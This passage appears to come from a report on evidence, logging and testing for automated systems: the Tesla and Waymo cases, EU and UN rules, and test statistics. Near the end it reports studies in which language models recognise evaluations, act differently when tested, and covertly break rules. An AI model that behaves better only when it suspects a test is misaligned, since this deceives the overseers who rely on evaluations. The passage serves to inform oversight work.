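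An expert for the plaintiffs eventually recovered traces of the snapshot from the car's computer. These showed that the car had sent it to Tesla's servers within minutes of the crash and then deleted its own copy. The plaintiffs used the data to argue that the car had detected the parked vehicle before hitting it. Tesla denied deliberately hiding anything. In August 2025 a jury held the company 33% responsible and ordered it to pay about $243 million, and Tesla said it would appeal. The jury decided claims about the car's design and warnings, not why Tesla could not produce the snapshot.

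The dispute shows a weakness in the usual arrangement, in which the company that might be liable also controls the evidence. Uploading data to a server can protect it from damage in a crash, but if the car then deletes the original, the company may hold the only complete copy. The car could instead keep a small file with the upload time and a digital fingerprint of the data, so that anyone could later check whether the company had handed over all of the data unaltered.

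### The Minab school strike

In military targeting, outsiders may have no access to any record. During the US-Israeli war on Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, a strike on a school in Minab killed about 120 children. US forces were using Palantir's AI-enabled targeting system, Maven, which had helped them strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) covers press reports in which US officials blamed outdated intelligence, over-reliance on AI and warnings that had been ignored. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November.

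Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). Maven reportedly used Anthropic's Claude at the time. The Next Web reported in June that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said a human makes the final decision, but that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike.

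These accounts could all be partly true. An old entry in a database may have marked the building as military, the software may have passed the entry on correctly, and a person may have approved it without checking. To settle this, a reviewer would need to know the date of each image and database entry, what the software showed its users, who received the warnings, and how long the person who approved the strike spent on it. A thousand targets in 24 hours averages one every 86 seconds, but that doesn't show how long each review took, since many people may have worked in parallel or prepared targets beforehand.

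Armed forces have good reasons to keep parts of the record secret, but they could still give all of it to an independent investigator with security clearance and publish the conclusions. Until something like that happens, there is too little public evidence to tell whether the software was at fault.

### Logging under the EU AI Act

*Article 12* of the EU AI Act will soon require developers to ensure that high-risk AI systems can record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The recorded events must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system in use.

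The article is much less specific about what to store. It sets minimum contents only for logs of remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces at a distance. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result. The appliedAI Institute's *Record-keeping* notes that the Act gives no specific guidance on which data other high-risk systems must record. A developer of emergency-call software could plausibly argue that it had complied by logging every alert with its time, even if the log left out the audio and model settings that a reviewer would need to reconstruct any decision.

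Logs may also be deleted before a review needs them. Article 19 of the EU AI Act requires providers, the companies that develop these systems or market them under their own name, to keep the logs for a period suited to the system's purpose and for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. Financial institutions keep them with the records that financial law already requires. Article 26 sets the same minimum for deployers, such as an ambulance service that uses the software, but only for logs under their control. Six months is short for a serious dispute, since the Benavides case reached a verdict more than six years after the crash. A sensible policy would suspend deletion of the relevant records as soon as someone reports harm.

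*EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, an article from the IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, says that most mid-sized companies have retention policies but often cannot show that these cover the AI system in question, or that anyone knows how to retrieve its logs. The article gives no survey figures, so this is an expert's impression, but a company could quickly check whether it has this problem by running the rehearsal described earlier.

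Under the Act's original timetable, many of these duties would have applied from August 2026. The amendments that the Commission proposed in November 2025 took effect on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). The logging duties now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, which include emergency-call software, and on 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in certain regulated products. These articles would not cover any of the four cases above, because the Act leaves cars mostly to vehicle law and excludes purely military systems.

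### The recorder in driverless cars

The driving rules that the UN vehicle-standards forum adopted on 24 June 2026 come closer to what investigators need. They require a data storage system for automated driving, a recorder similar to an aircraft's black box. The regulation will not be in force before the end of January 2027, because countries have six months to object under a notice from the United Nations (2026) dated 30 July. It will not take effect if more than a fifth of the participating countries object. UN News had expected the rules to take effect in about a month.

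In *Regulatory preparation for ADS approval*, Chen and Hynd (2025) explain that such a recorder should log the time whenever the automated system takes or gives up control, asks a person to take over, begins an emergency manoeuvre, or detects a collision or a severe fault. An event such as a collision should also trigger a more detailed recording of the car's behaviour before, during and after it. Chen and Hynd work for TRL, a transport research company that advised the UK government on the rules.

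Many cars have a crash recorder, but it typically saves data only if the impact is severe enough to set off the airbags. Chen and Hynd point out that it may record nothing when the car hits a pedestrian or cyclist. An ordinary car could therefore have no record of a crash like the one that killed Herzberg.

In April 2026 the UN's expert group on these recorders agreed to require images from seven seconds before the triggering event to seven seconds after it, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Seven seconds would have been just enough to cover the 5.6 seconds between the first radar detection and the impact in the Uber crash. Recording after the event matters too, because the Cruise taxi dragged the pedestrian after it first stopped.

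The choice of trigger is harder for lorries and buses. The vehicle makers' and parts suppliers' associations, OICA and CLEPA, argue in *Time-series data-recording triggers for heavy vehicles* (2026) that sudden deceleration is a poor sign of a crash. It happens so often, they say, that a recorder could not keep the detailed data from every case for several months. They would rather use a detected collision, together with either an airbag signal or a new independent trigger. Manufacturers have an interest in storing less, but their point is sound, because a recorder full of ordinary braking may have no room for the crash. However, a trigger that relies on a detected collision can miss a crash if the vehicle does not detect that it has hit someone.

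The rules may also make disputes like the one in *Benavides* less likely. Under the *ADS guidance and interpretation document* from UNECE, the UN commission that hosts the forum, recorder data must be readily retrievable through a publicly available standard interface, whether the data are on the vehicle or elsewhere. An investigator could then read the data without the manufacturer's tools, though this does not help if the manufacturer has lost the data.

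The recorder is designed mainly to show what the car did and who was in control. Investigators would probably still need the software's intermediate results and exact version to find out why it misclassified a pedestrian, and those are in the manufacturer's logs. In the Uber case, those logs provided nearly all the useful detail.

### Trading records and the FCA's review

RTS 6, the European regulation on trading algorithms, requires high-frequency trading firms to record every order, including the person or algorithm responsible for it, and keep the records for five years. Separate European rules that took effect in 2018 required these firms to keep their clocks within 100 microseconds of universal time, so that regulators could sequence orders from different firms correctly.

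Order and execution records are very good for showing who traded what and when. They are less useful for explaining why, because an order record does not include all the market data the algorithm had received or its own tally of its positions. A complete list of Knight's 4 million executions would have shown the damage, but to find the cause, investigators also had to know which code was on the eighth server and what the reused flag did there.

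The UK Financial Conduct Authority's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) examined how ten firms that trade with their own money followed the UK version of RTS 6. It found that all ten had adequate controls on outgoing orders and that most kept a complete inventory of their algorithms. The best inventories described what each algorithm was supposed to do, who owned it, who could operate it and what risk limits applied. Without the description of intended behaviour, a reviewer cannot tell whether a strange series of orders was a fault.

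Other firms had gaps that would hamper a later review. Some inventories did not name the people approved to operate an algorithm. Some firms tested without written procedures, and others had not clearly defined what counted as a material change. Poorly defined procedures for conformance tests sometimes led to poor records of those tests. The FCA had already asked for better documentation of development and testing in 2018, although it found that firms' self-assessments had improved since.

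The review does not give the number of firms with each problem, and ten firms are too few to represent the whole market. Its criticism of record-keeping concerns test results rather than logs of live decisions. The FCA's *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025), a later reply to a freedom-of-information request, states that the regulator had used attestations, which formally hold firms to required improvements, with two of the ten. It had made no further data requests since the review. The FCA did not report asking any firm to rebuild a past trading decision from its records. Adding this exercise to its next review would take little effort and be revealing.

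## What a run of passed tests proves about the failure rate

Even with perfect records, a tester may have no failures to reconstruct. In the trucking study described earlier, 2,000 random simulations ended without a collision. A result like this puts an upper limit on the failure rate, but the limit is often higher than people expect.

### The bound from a clean run

Suppose a system fails each test with the same unknown probability *p*, and the result of one test has no effect on the others. It passes one test with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* tests in a row with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Testers usually look for the failure rate at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance of happening:

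(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = −2.996. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

For the 2,000 truck simulations, the bound is 0.15%, or about one collision in 670 runs. Even if the simulated cut-ins matched real ones perfectly, a truck that met ten a day could crash about every two months without contradicting the result. The 3 becomes 4.6 for 99% confidence, or 4.7 for 95% confidence if exactly one run failed.

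The formula also assumes that the tests are a fair sample of real use. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, state that each test case must be as likely to come up in testing as in operation. Hand-picked replays do not meet this condition. The tester must also notice every failure, and poor logs can hide some.

### What "95% confidence" means

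The 95% confidence level means that if the true failure rate were above 0.15%, a tester would see no failures in 2,000 runs at most 5% of the time. The probability that the rate is below 0.15% may not be 95%, because it also depends on how likely the system was to be faulty before anyone tested it.

Suppose 100 systems take the test, and each is either perfect or fails 0.15% of the time. If 50 are faulty, two or three of them will pass by luck, along with the 50 perfect ones, so about 5% of the systems that pass are faulty. If 95 are faulty, about five of them will pass, along with the five perfect ones, so nearly half of the systems that pass are faulty, even though the test and its confidence level are the same.

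### The RAND calculation

Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to Safety* (2016), a report from the US research institute RAND, applied the bound to self-driving cars. US drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. A fleet would have to drive 3/0.0000000109, or about 275 million miles, without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Scanlon and colleagues give a 2024 rate of 1.20 deaths per 100 million miles, which lowers the requirement to about 250 million miles.

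This is the easiest version of the question, because the cars are assumed to have a perfect record and need only be shown to be no worse than average. Kalra and Paddock also calculated what it would take to answer two harder questions.

| What the fleet has to show, with 95% confidence | Miles needed for deaths | Miles needed for reported injuries |
|---|---|---|
| Its rate is no higher than human drivers', given no failures | 275 million | 3.9 million |
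| Its own rate, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million |
| Its rate is lower than human drivers', if it is really 20% lower | 11 billion | 161 million |

The mileage in the last row gives the fleet an 80% chance of demonstrating the improvement. If the cars were only 5% safer, they would need 215 billion miles to demonstrate a lower death rate. Large improvements take far fewer miles to detect than small ones. A drop in the injury rate also takes far fewer miles to detect than a drop in the death rate, because injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths.

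### Tests that pass or fail together

Now suppose a developer replays 20 recorded incidents, makes 100 variants of each, and gets 2,000 passes, the same number as in the truck simulations. If the software always handles either all the variants of an incident or none of them, testing one variant of each would give the same information. The developer has effectively run only 20 tests, and solving (1 − *p*)<sup>20</sup> = 0.05 gives an upper bound on the failure rate of about 14%, or one incident in seven.

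Usually the dependence is only partial. A storm can cause a car to make several mistakes in a row, or one error can corrupt the software's memory and lead to more. Salako and Zhao use a model in which *λ* is the probability that a failure on one run is followed by a failure on the next. When failures are rare overall, the model gives a bound of roughly

*p* ≈ 3 / (*n* × (1 − *λ*))

If *λ* is 0.9, failures come in bursts of ten on average, so 2,000 clean runs count as only 200 and the bound rises from 0.15% to 1.5%. Clean runs contain no failures from which to estimate *λ*, so the tester has to judge it from how the tests were made. The tester can reduce *λ* by restarting the software between runs and using more incidents with fewer variants of each.

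### The 1993 argument against relying on testing

For the most critical aircraft functions, a common target is less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. By the formula above, showing this would take 3 billion hours without a failure. A thousand copies of the system running continuously would need about 340 years.

Two papers published in 1993 argued that testing alone cannot demonstrate such targets. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered two ways round the problem. The first is to extrapolate from the falling failure rate as developers fix faults, but Butler and Finelli found that this still takes far too much testing. The second is to run several separately written programs and let them outvote a faulty one. This works well if the programs fail independently, but testers cannot confirm independence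 at such low failure rates.

Littlewood and Strigini conclude in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* that, without other evidence, a system that has run for some period without failing has only about an even chance of getting through another period of the same length. A year of testing without failure therefore provides useful evidence about the next year or so, but almost none about the next 100,000 years.

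The argument does not apply to modest targets. About 3,000 tests without a failure are enough for a bound of one failure in 1,000, and many developers could run that many. The argument also does not rule out that other evidence, such as the design of the system, could make up for some of the missing tests.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) introduces a way to include that other evidence. In an ordinary Bayesian analysis, the assessor must assign a probability to every possible failure rate before testing, which usually means inventing details that nobody can justify. When the tests produce few or no failures, those details can determine the result.

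Conservative Bayesian inference, which the previous section used to analyse logs, asks for much less. To analyse a clean run, the assessor needs only a target failure rate *ε* and the probability *θ*, before testing, that the system meets it. Many complete sets of beliefs fit those two numbers, and the theorem finds the one that leads to the least confidence. After *n* tests without a failure, the confidence that the rate is below a required limit *p*, where *p* is higher than *ε*, is at least

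*θ*(1 − *ε*)<sup>*n*</sup> / [*θ*(1 − *ε*)<sup>*n*</sup> + (1 − *θ*)(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>]

In the worst case, a good system only just meets the target and a bad one is right at the limit. The good system then has its highest chance of failing during the tests, and the bad one has its highest chance of passing them all.

Suppose an assessor is 90% sure that a system fails no more than once in 10,000 tests, and wants to be 95% sure that it fails less than once in 1,000. The system then passes 830 tests in a row. A system that fails once in 10,000 tests would do this 92% of the time, and one that fails once in 1,000 would do it 44% of the time. Weighting these by the assessor's prior belief gives 0.9 × 0.92 = 0.83 for the first system and 0.1 × 0.44 = 0.044 for the second. The first figure is 95% of the total, so the assessor has reached the required confidence. Without the prior belief,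 the assessor would need about 3,000 passed tests.

| Prior confidence that the rate is at most 1 in 10,000 | Clean tests needed for 95% confidence that it is below 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5,710 |
| 50% | 3,270 |
| 90% | 830 |
| 95% | 0 |

Zhao and colleagues found that an assessor who starts out 90% sure that self-driving cars are 100 times safer than human drivers would need 69 million miles without a death, instead of RAND's 275 million. An assessor who is only 10% sure would need 476 million.

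One objection is that the result depends mostly on the prior belief. In the 830-test example, the tests only raise the assessor's confidence from 90% to 95%, and an assessor who starts at 95% need not test at all. Also, if the assessor's only prior belief is about *ε*, no number of passed tests can support a claim that the rate is lower than *ε*. An assessor who wants to show a rate of one failure in a billion hours therefore needs good evidence before testing begins that the rate is at least that low. Zhao and colleagues accept that some targets will remain too strict to verify, so their method only partly answers the 1993 argument.

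The advantage can also disappear after one failure. Suppose the same assessor believes that no system of this kind could fail less often than once in a million tests. If one test fails, the total number of tests needed rises from 830 to about 7,660, compared with about 4,740 for someone using the ordinary bound. A failure would be very unlikely if the system were as good as the assessor hoped, so it is strong evidence that the system is worse.

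### Where prior confidence comes from

Zhao and colleagues suggest starting with the record of similar systems. If developers built and checked ten earlier systems in the same way, and nine turned out to meet the target after long use, 90% looks like a reasonable starting point. But with only ten systems, the 95% confidence interval for the true proportion runs from about 55% to almost 100%. At 55%, the assessor needs about 3,000 clean tests, so the prior belief no longer helps.

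Another source of prior confidence is a safety monitor like the one in the previous section, if it is simple enough for engineers to verify by conventional methods. This source seems the most convincing, provided that the monitor does not rely on the same faulty sensor data as the software it checks.

Simulation results can also support the prior belief, but the assessor must not count the same runs again as tests. A more basic danger is that the developer wants to release the product and can easily convince itself that 90% is justified. The method avoids unjustified assumptions about the detailed shape of a belief, but it does not correct for a value of *θ* that is too high. A good check is to recalculate the result with a much lower value and see whether the decision changes.

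### When a longer clean run lowers confidence

Salako and Zhao combined conservative Bayesian inference with doubt about whether test runs are independent, and found that more passed tests can lower confidence in a system. Suppose an assessor is 75% sure that a system fails no more than once in 100,000 runs, sees a 5% chance that the runs all pass or fail together, and wants to show that the system fails less than once in 10,000 runs. By their theorem, the assessor's confidence in that limit rises to about 90% after 30,000 runs without a failure, but falls to about 43% after 300,000.

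Even a system exactly at the target should fail about three times in 300,000 runs, and it would have only a 5% chance of no failures. A perfect record would be unsurprising if the tests were too easy or the tester's software missed errors. As the record grows, flawed testing becomes a more plausible explanation than a good system.

In these circumstances, a few isolated failures can eventually give an assessor more confidence than no failures would, because they show that the tests can detect a fault. The fall in confidence also does not occur if the system might have no faults at all, which is possible for some simple shutdown systems in nuclear plants. But confidence may still not reach the target. An assessor who is 70% sure that such a system is perfect, and sees a 10% chance that the tests all pass or fail together, can never exceed 87.5% confidence.

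Few developers will run enough tests to reach the point where confidence falls. Developers should check the tests early, for example by planting known faults and confirming that the tests catch them.

### New versions and new surroundings

A clean test record applies only to the exact version tested, under the conditions of the test. A company that released software monthly would never accumulate enough miles if it restarted the count after every update, but carrying the whole count over would assume that no update ever makes the system worse.

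Zhao and colleagues offer a compromise in which the assessor states a probability that the new version is no worse than the old one. In their example, the old version has driven 69 million miles without a death, which is just enough for 95% confidence that it is at least as safe as human drivers.

| Confidence that the new version is no worse | Further miles without a death |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0 |
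| 99% | 19 million |
| 80% | 170 million |

A 1% doubt therefore adds 19 million miles of testing. In the last row, the new version needs 170 million miles, more than the 69 million the old version needed from scratch. This is because the assessor had direct evidence that the old version met its target, but knows only that the new one is probably no worse. If the original 90% belief applies equally well to the new version, it makes sense to assess that version directly. Developers can support a claim of "no worse" by running both versions on the same cases, although those cases may not include whatever the update broke.

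The same calculation works for a move to another city, but conditions can also change considerably within one city. Scanlon and colleagues cite a study of an automated fleet in San Francisco. The fleet first drove in areas where human drivers crashed less often than the county average. After the commercial launch, it spent more time in dense areas, and human drivers on its mix of streets crashed at a rate over 30% above the county average. A developer who knows how the mix has changed can give more weight to the miles driven on busier streets, but weighting cannot help with conditions the fleet has never driven in, such as snow.

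Some developers also point to a falling number of *disengagements*, in which a safety driver takes over from the software. Zhao and colleagues consider this trend useful for planning but not for supporting safety claims. The number might fall because the software has improved, or because safety drivers trust it more and wait longer before stepping in.

### What driverless miles now show

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver. That is almost the 275 million in the RAND calculation, but the record includes at least one death. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) describes a crash in September 2025 in which a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car that was turning into a car park. The rider was thrown into the path of another car and died in hospital. Waymo's software may not have been to blame, but the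 human death rate includes deaths regardless of fault, so a fair comparison has to count this death too.

Even if this were the only death, the 95% upper bound on the death rate would be about 1.75 per 100 million miles, which is above the US average of 1.20. A fleet with the US average rate would average 3.3 deaths over this distance, and would have about a one-in-six chance of one or none. The US average also includes rural roads and motorways, so it is only a rough standard for city taxis. Waymo says it does not yet have enough miles for a statistical comparison of deaths.

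The evidence on injuries is much stronger. Waymo compares its number of crashes with the number human drivers would have over the same distance in the same areas, excluding motorways.

| Type of crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | About 58 | About 3 | 95% |
| Any injury | About 1,020 | About 180 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | About 440 | About 80 | 82% |

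These differences are far too large to be due to chance. The figure for all injuries depends on an estimate of how many human drivers' crashes go unreported, but the reduction in airbag crashes is just as large without that adjustment. An independent study by IIHS, covering about 50 million driverless miles up to the end of 2024, found 81% fewer injury crashes. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) cites an earlier comparison at 7.1 million miles that found 80% fewer. The reduction has stayed about the same while the distance has grown almost fortyfold.

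The results vary by place and type of crash. IIHS found 76% fewer crashes of all kinds in Phoenix, 35% fewer in San Francisco, and 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small. In Waymo's own data, injury crashes between vehicles at intersections fell by 96%, but rear-end injury crashes fell by only 48%. Understanding AI looked at 78 Waymo crashes that caused an injury or set off an airbag, and found that another vehicle had rear-ended the Waymo car in 48 of them.

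Waymo's figures also combine many software versions. The company argues, reasonably, that splitting them up would leave too few miles for each version. The 82% is therefore an average for the fleet over several years, and a fault in the latest update might barely affect it.

Other companies' miles are of little use for this purpose. Understanding AI reports that Apollo Go, the driverless taxi service of the Chinese company Baidu, announced in February 2026 that it had driven over 118 million driverless miles, but China publishes no crash data. In the United States, companies have to report crashes but not mileage, and IIHS could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo because no other company volunteered its driverless mileage.

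All of this evidence came after deployment. Waymo describes it as a later check on the safety case it uses to decide whether to release a new version. Scanlon and colleagues note that a technology has no road record when it first goes into service, so estimates of its safety have to come from tests. Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, and the comparison at 7.1 million miles appeared in a journal four years later.

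## Why a system can pass its tests and fail in use

Waymo's cars had a good injury record, but they blocked streets in San Francisco during a power cut in December 2025. A system can pass its tests and still fail in use because it meets conditions nobody tested, a repair is incomplete, something changes after approval, or it behaves differently when tested. More test miles of the usual kind would do little about most of these causes.

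### Many cars failing at once

On 20 December 2025 nearly a third of San Francisco lost power, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo designs its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. But sometimes a car sends remote staff a request to confirm that it can proceed, and waits at the junction for the answer.

In a filing with California's utilities regulator, Waymo (2026) reported that 829 of its cars drove in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 p.m. They had no notable trouble in the first few hours. At about 5 p.m., requests for confirmation rose far above usual, answers slowed, and some cars stood still at dark junctions. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m.

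Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that day. The filing also reports 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, and in over 96% of them the car then drove on by itself. Some of these stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion, so the two figures do not show the share of dark signals at which a car got stuck.

SFMTA, the city's transport agency, identified 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars that afternoon and evening, compared with six on the previous Saturday (*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency*, 2026). A stationary Waymo car blocked an ambulance, which arrived 40 minutes late. Emergency dispatchers spent more than two and a half hours on 31 calls to Waymo's hotline, mostly on hold. According to the county transportation authority, SFCTA, Waymo told a later hearing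 that the surge in requests had delayed the hotline too. The city therefore had trouble getting cars moved when more of them were in the way.

A simple model shows why such a backlog can appear suddenly. Suppose remote staff can answer 10 requests a minute, and each car drives for an average of 30 minutes during a blackout before it needs an answer. A fleet of 300 cars sends 10 requests a minute, which the staff can just handle. With 600 cars, the staff can still keep only 300 moving, so at any given moment the other 300 are waiting, for about 30 minutes each. A test with even a hundred cars would not reveal this problem.

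These numbers are invented, but Waymo's explanation fits the pattern. The company had introduced the confirmation checks as a precaution early in its deployment, and they had worked during smaller power cuts. It is sensible for an uncertain car to wait for an answer, unless hundreds of cars are doing so at once. Stanford CIS, a Stanford University law centre, points out that some of the cars were also blocking each other. Staff may then have to free them in a particular order, which is difficult if they handle each car separately.

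Waymo has since added an internal alert for sudden increases in cars' requests for help with dark traffic signals. It can also mark an area as blacked out, so that cars there make fewer requests. Both changes should help in another power cut, but an earthquake could bring down the mobile network and block roads as well. Philip Koopman, an autonomous vehicle specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, argued in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that regulators should now demand proof that the cars would handle an earthquake properly.

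The best remedy is to test the fleet and its remote staff together. Engineers can simulate hundreds of cars needing help at once, send the requests to real staff in a training exercise, and measure how long the answers take. They also need to decide what a car should do if no answer comes within, say, a minute. San Francisco wants companies to write emergency plans that grow with their fleets and to rehearse them with the city. Waymo told the regulator that the event raised no safety or reliability issues that the new rules should address. The city has the stronger case, because its dispatchers had called the hotline five times during an earlier emergency, on 8 June 2025, and spent a total of 38 minutes on the calls without getting an effective response, which was a warning of the problem.

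### A known situation that still goes wrong

A system can fail in a situation its designers foresaw. Drivers in Texas must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights or has extended its stop arm, and Waymo had designed its cars to do so. In autumn 2025, some of the cars stopped or slowed down as required but then drove on too early.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 August 2025 | Waymo issues the software release with the fault |
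| 22 September 2025 | First known case |
| 5–17 November 2025 | Waymo installs a repair on all affected cars |
| 10 December 2025 | Waymo files a recall covering 3,067 vehicles |
| 12 January 2026 | A Waymo car passes a school bus in Austin, Texas |
| 6 November 2026 | The federal road-safety agency opens a review of the repair |

In the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo stated that it had validated the repair before installing it and that the fault had caused no collisions, though it knew of 12 traffic citations. The Austin Independent School District's letter to Waymo, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), lists 19 violations since the start of the school year. Five came after Waymo wrote to reassure the district on 5 November. Waymo began installing the repair that day, so some of the five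 may have involved cars that did not have it yet.

In early December, the district offered its buses and a car park for more tests. School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* describes a four-hour session with two Waymo cars and seven buses of different makes. Afterwards, the district recorded another two or three violations. A car park was probably the wrong place to look for this fault, because it occurred when the software classified the car as holding up the bus or another priority vehicle, and that classification depends on surrounding traffic.

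The 12 January case had a different cause. According to the NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. It sent remote staff a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. An agent in Michigan wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out. Better driving software would not have helped if it still acted on the wrong answer. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, so a count of Waymo's violations does not show whether its cars behave worse than human drivers.

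The agency's review, known as a recall query, covers 2,895 vehicles. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents the agency identified happened after Waymo said it had finished the repair. This is a bad sign but not proof that the repair failed, because the period after the repair was probably much longer. For example, if there were ten violations in the two months before a repair and 15 in the six months after it, the monthly rate would have halved. NHTSA has kept the total confidential. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) notes that a recall query is not a finding. Waymo says it has received no citations since March.

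Waymo could use its own recordings to compare the number of violations per 1,000 encounters with stopped buses before and after the repair. That count would include cases where no camera or police officer caught the car. To prevent errors like the one in January, Waymo could mix recorded buses into its remote staff's work and count the wrong answers. It could also program the car to remain stopped whenever its own sensors detect an extended stop arm, regardless of the remote agent's answer.

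Even a rare error of this kind will recur in a large fleet. When NHTSA (2025) opened its first investigation, Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week. The agency judged from this mileage, and from what Waymo had told it, that earlier incidents were likely.

### Changes after approval

Waymo introduced the school-bus fault while improving another part of the software. The cars already had features to keep them from holding up priority vehicles, which had not caused the problem before. The August release changed how the software predicted the movements of other road users. With the new predictions, the software sometimes classified its own car as an obstruction and moved it out of the way, past the bus.

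A test of the predictions alone might well have shown an improvement. The fault came from combining them with an older feature, as with the reused flag at Knight Capital. After an update, engineers therefore need to retest every function that uses the changed output, which is manageable if they have recorded which parts depend on which. If one learned model does all the driving, they have no such record and should rerun the whole case library.

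A setting can also become unsuitable without anyone changing it. Waymo kept its rule about asking for confirmation while its fleet and the number of possible requests grew. A company can guard against this by recording the assumptions behind each setting, such as a maximum of 300 cars per shift of remote staff, and reviewing the setting when an assumption no longer holds.

A system's surroundings may change faster than developers can write new software. In a recall notice about flooded roads, NHTSA (2026) warned that Waymo's cars might slow down and then drive into standing water on faster roads. Waymo had no permanent repair yet, so it tightened its weather limits and updated its maps by 20 April. The cars might also enter closed motorway construction zones at speed (NHTSA, 2026), so Waymo restricted motorway driving while it worked on the software.

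Narrowing the operational design domain like this works quickly and needs little new driving code. However, the company loses some business and must know when a car is about to leave the permitted conditions. For example, a weather limit based on a forecast will not keep a car away from flooding caused by a burst water main.

### Systems that behave differently when tested

All the failures described so far were accidents, but Volkswagen programmed its diesel cars to cheat on emissions tests. In 2013, researchers from West Virginia University measured the exhaust from two of its models on ordinary roads. One emitted 15 to 35 times as much nitrogen oxide as US law allowed, and the other 5 to 20 times as much, although both had met the limit in a laboratory.

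In its notice of violation of September 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency described how Volkswagen's engine software behaved differently in tests and in normal driving. The software monitored the steering wheel, speed, engine running time and air pressure. It turned the emission controls fully on when these matched the official test procedure, and made them less effective in normal driving. Volkswagen eventually acknowledged that about 11 million cars worldwide had such software.

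Repeating the laboratory test would have produced the same good result every time. The remedy was to measure the cars' emissions on the road, which the EU has required for new car models since 2017. Regulators can also vary the official test and keep some details secret, which makes it harder for software to recognise.

Language models can learn to recognise tests without anyone programming them to. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham, Edkins and colleagues gave several models 1,000 prompts and transcripts and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, had an AUC of 0.83, where 0.5 is chance. The human comparison group scored 0.92.

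That study measured what models can do when asked, whereas Anthropic has reported how often its models consider unprompted that they may be in a test. Its system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025), a report published with the model, found that the model mentioned a possible test in about 13% of transcripts from automated behavioural tests. For Claude Mythos Preview (2026), Anthropic estimated that the model privately suspected a test in about 29% of transcripts, usually without saying so. The two figures come from different methods, so the increase is not reliable evidence of a trend.

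None of these numbers measures how often a model misbehaves. A model may recognise a test and act exactly as it would otherwise. To find out whether recognising a test changes a model's behaviour, researchers have to vary how strongly the model believes it is being tested. OpenAI and the evaluation company Apollo Research did this in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025). After they trained OpenAI's o3 model not to break rules covertly, the rate of such actions in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. But they also found that awareness of being tested made covert actions less common, so the training probably accounts for only part of the improvement.

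The possible error is easy to calculate. Let *r* be the share of tests a model recognises, *b*<sub>1</sub> its rate of bad decisions in those tests and *b*<sub>2</sub> its rate in all other situations. The tests will then show a rate of

*r* × *b*<sub>1</sub> + (1 − *r*) × *b*<sub>2</sub>

If a model recognises 80% of tests as tests, and makes bad decisions in 1% of those and 10% of all other cases, testers will measure a bad-decision rate of 2.8%. The rate in use will be 10%, provided that the model never mistakes real use for a test. If the model makes bad decisions equally often whether or not it recognises a test, the measured rate will match the rate in use, however many tests it recognises.

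In early 2026, Apollo Research found that Claude Opus 4.6 recognised preliminary tests as tests so often that Apollo did not consider the results much evidence about the model's alignment. When Anthropic suppressed Sonnet 4.5's internal signals for being tested, the model sometimes behaved worse. Neither study involved a driving system or a trading algorithm, so the findings matter mainly where a language model makes the decision. Testers can make tests harder to recognise by building them from real tasks and data. A silent trial goes further because it runs the system on live inputs.

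### The UN driving rules

A fixed test would have missed most of the failures above. The automated-driving rules that the UN vehicle-standards forum adopted on 24 June 2026 rely much less on such tests than traditional vehicle rules do. They consist of two documents with a shared technical basis. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains that UN Regulation No. 185 binds the countries that apply it, which are expected to include EU members and Japan, and that these countries recognise each other's approvals. The Global Technical Regulation is a non-binding template for a wider group that includes the United States, China and Canada.

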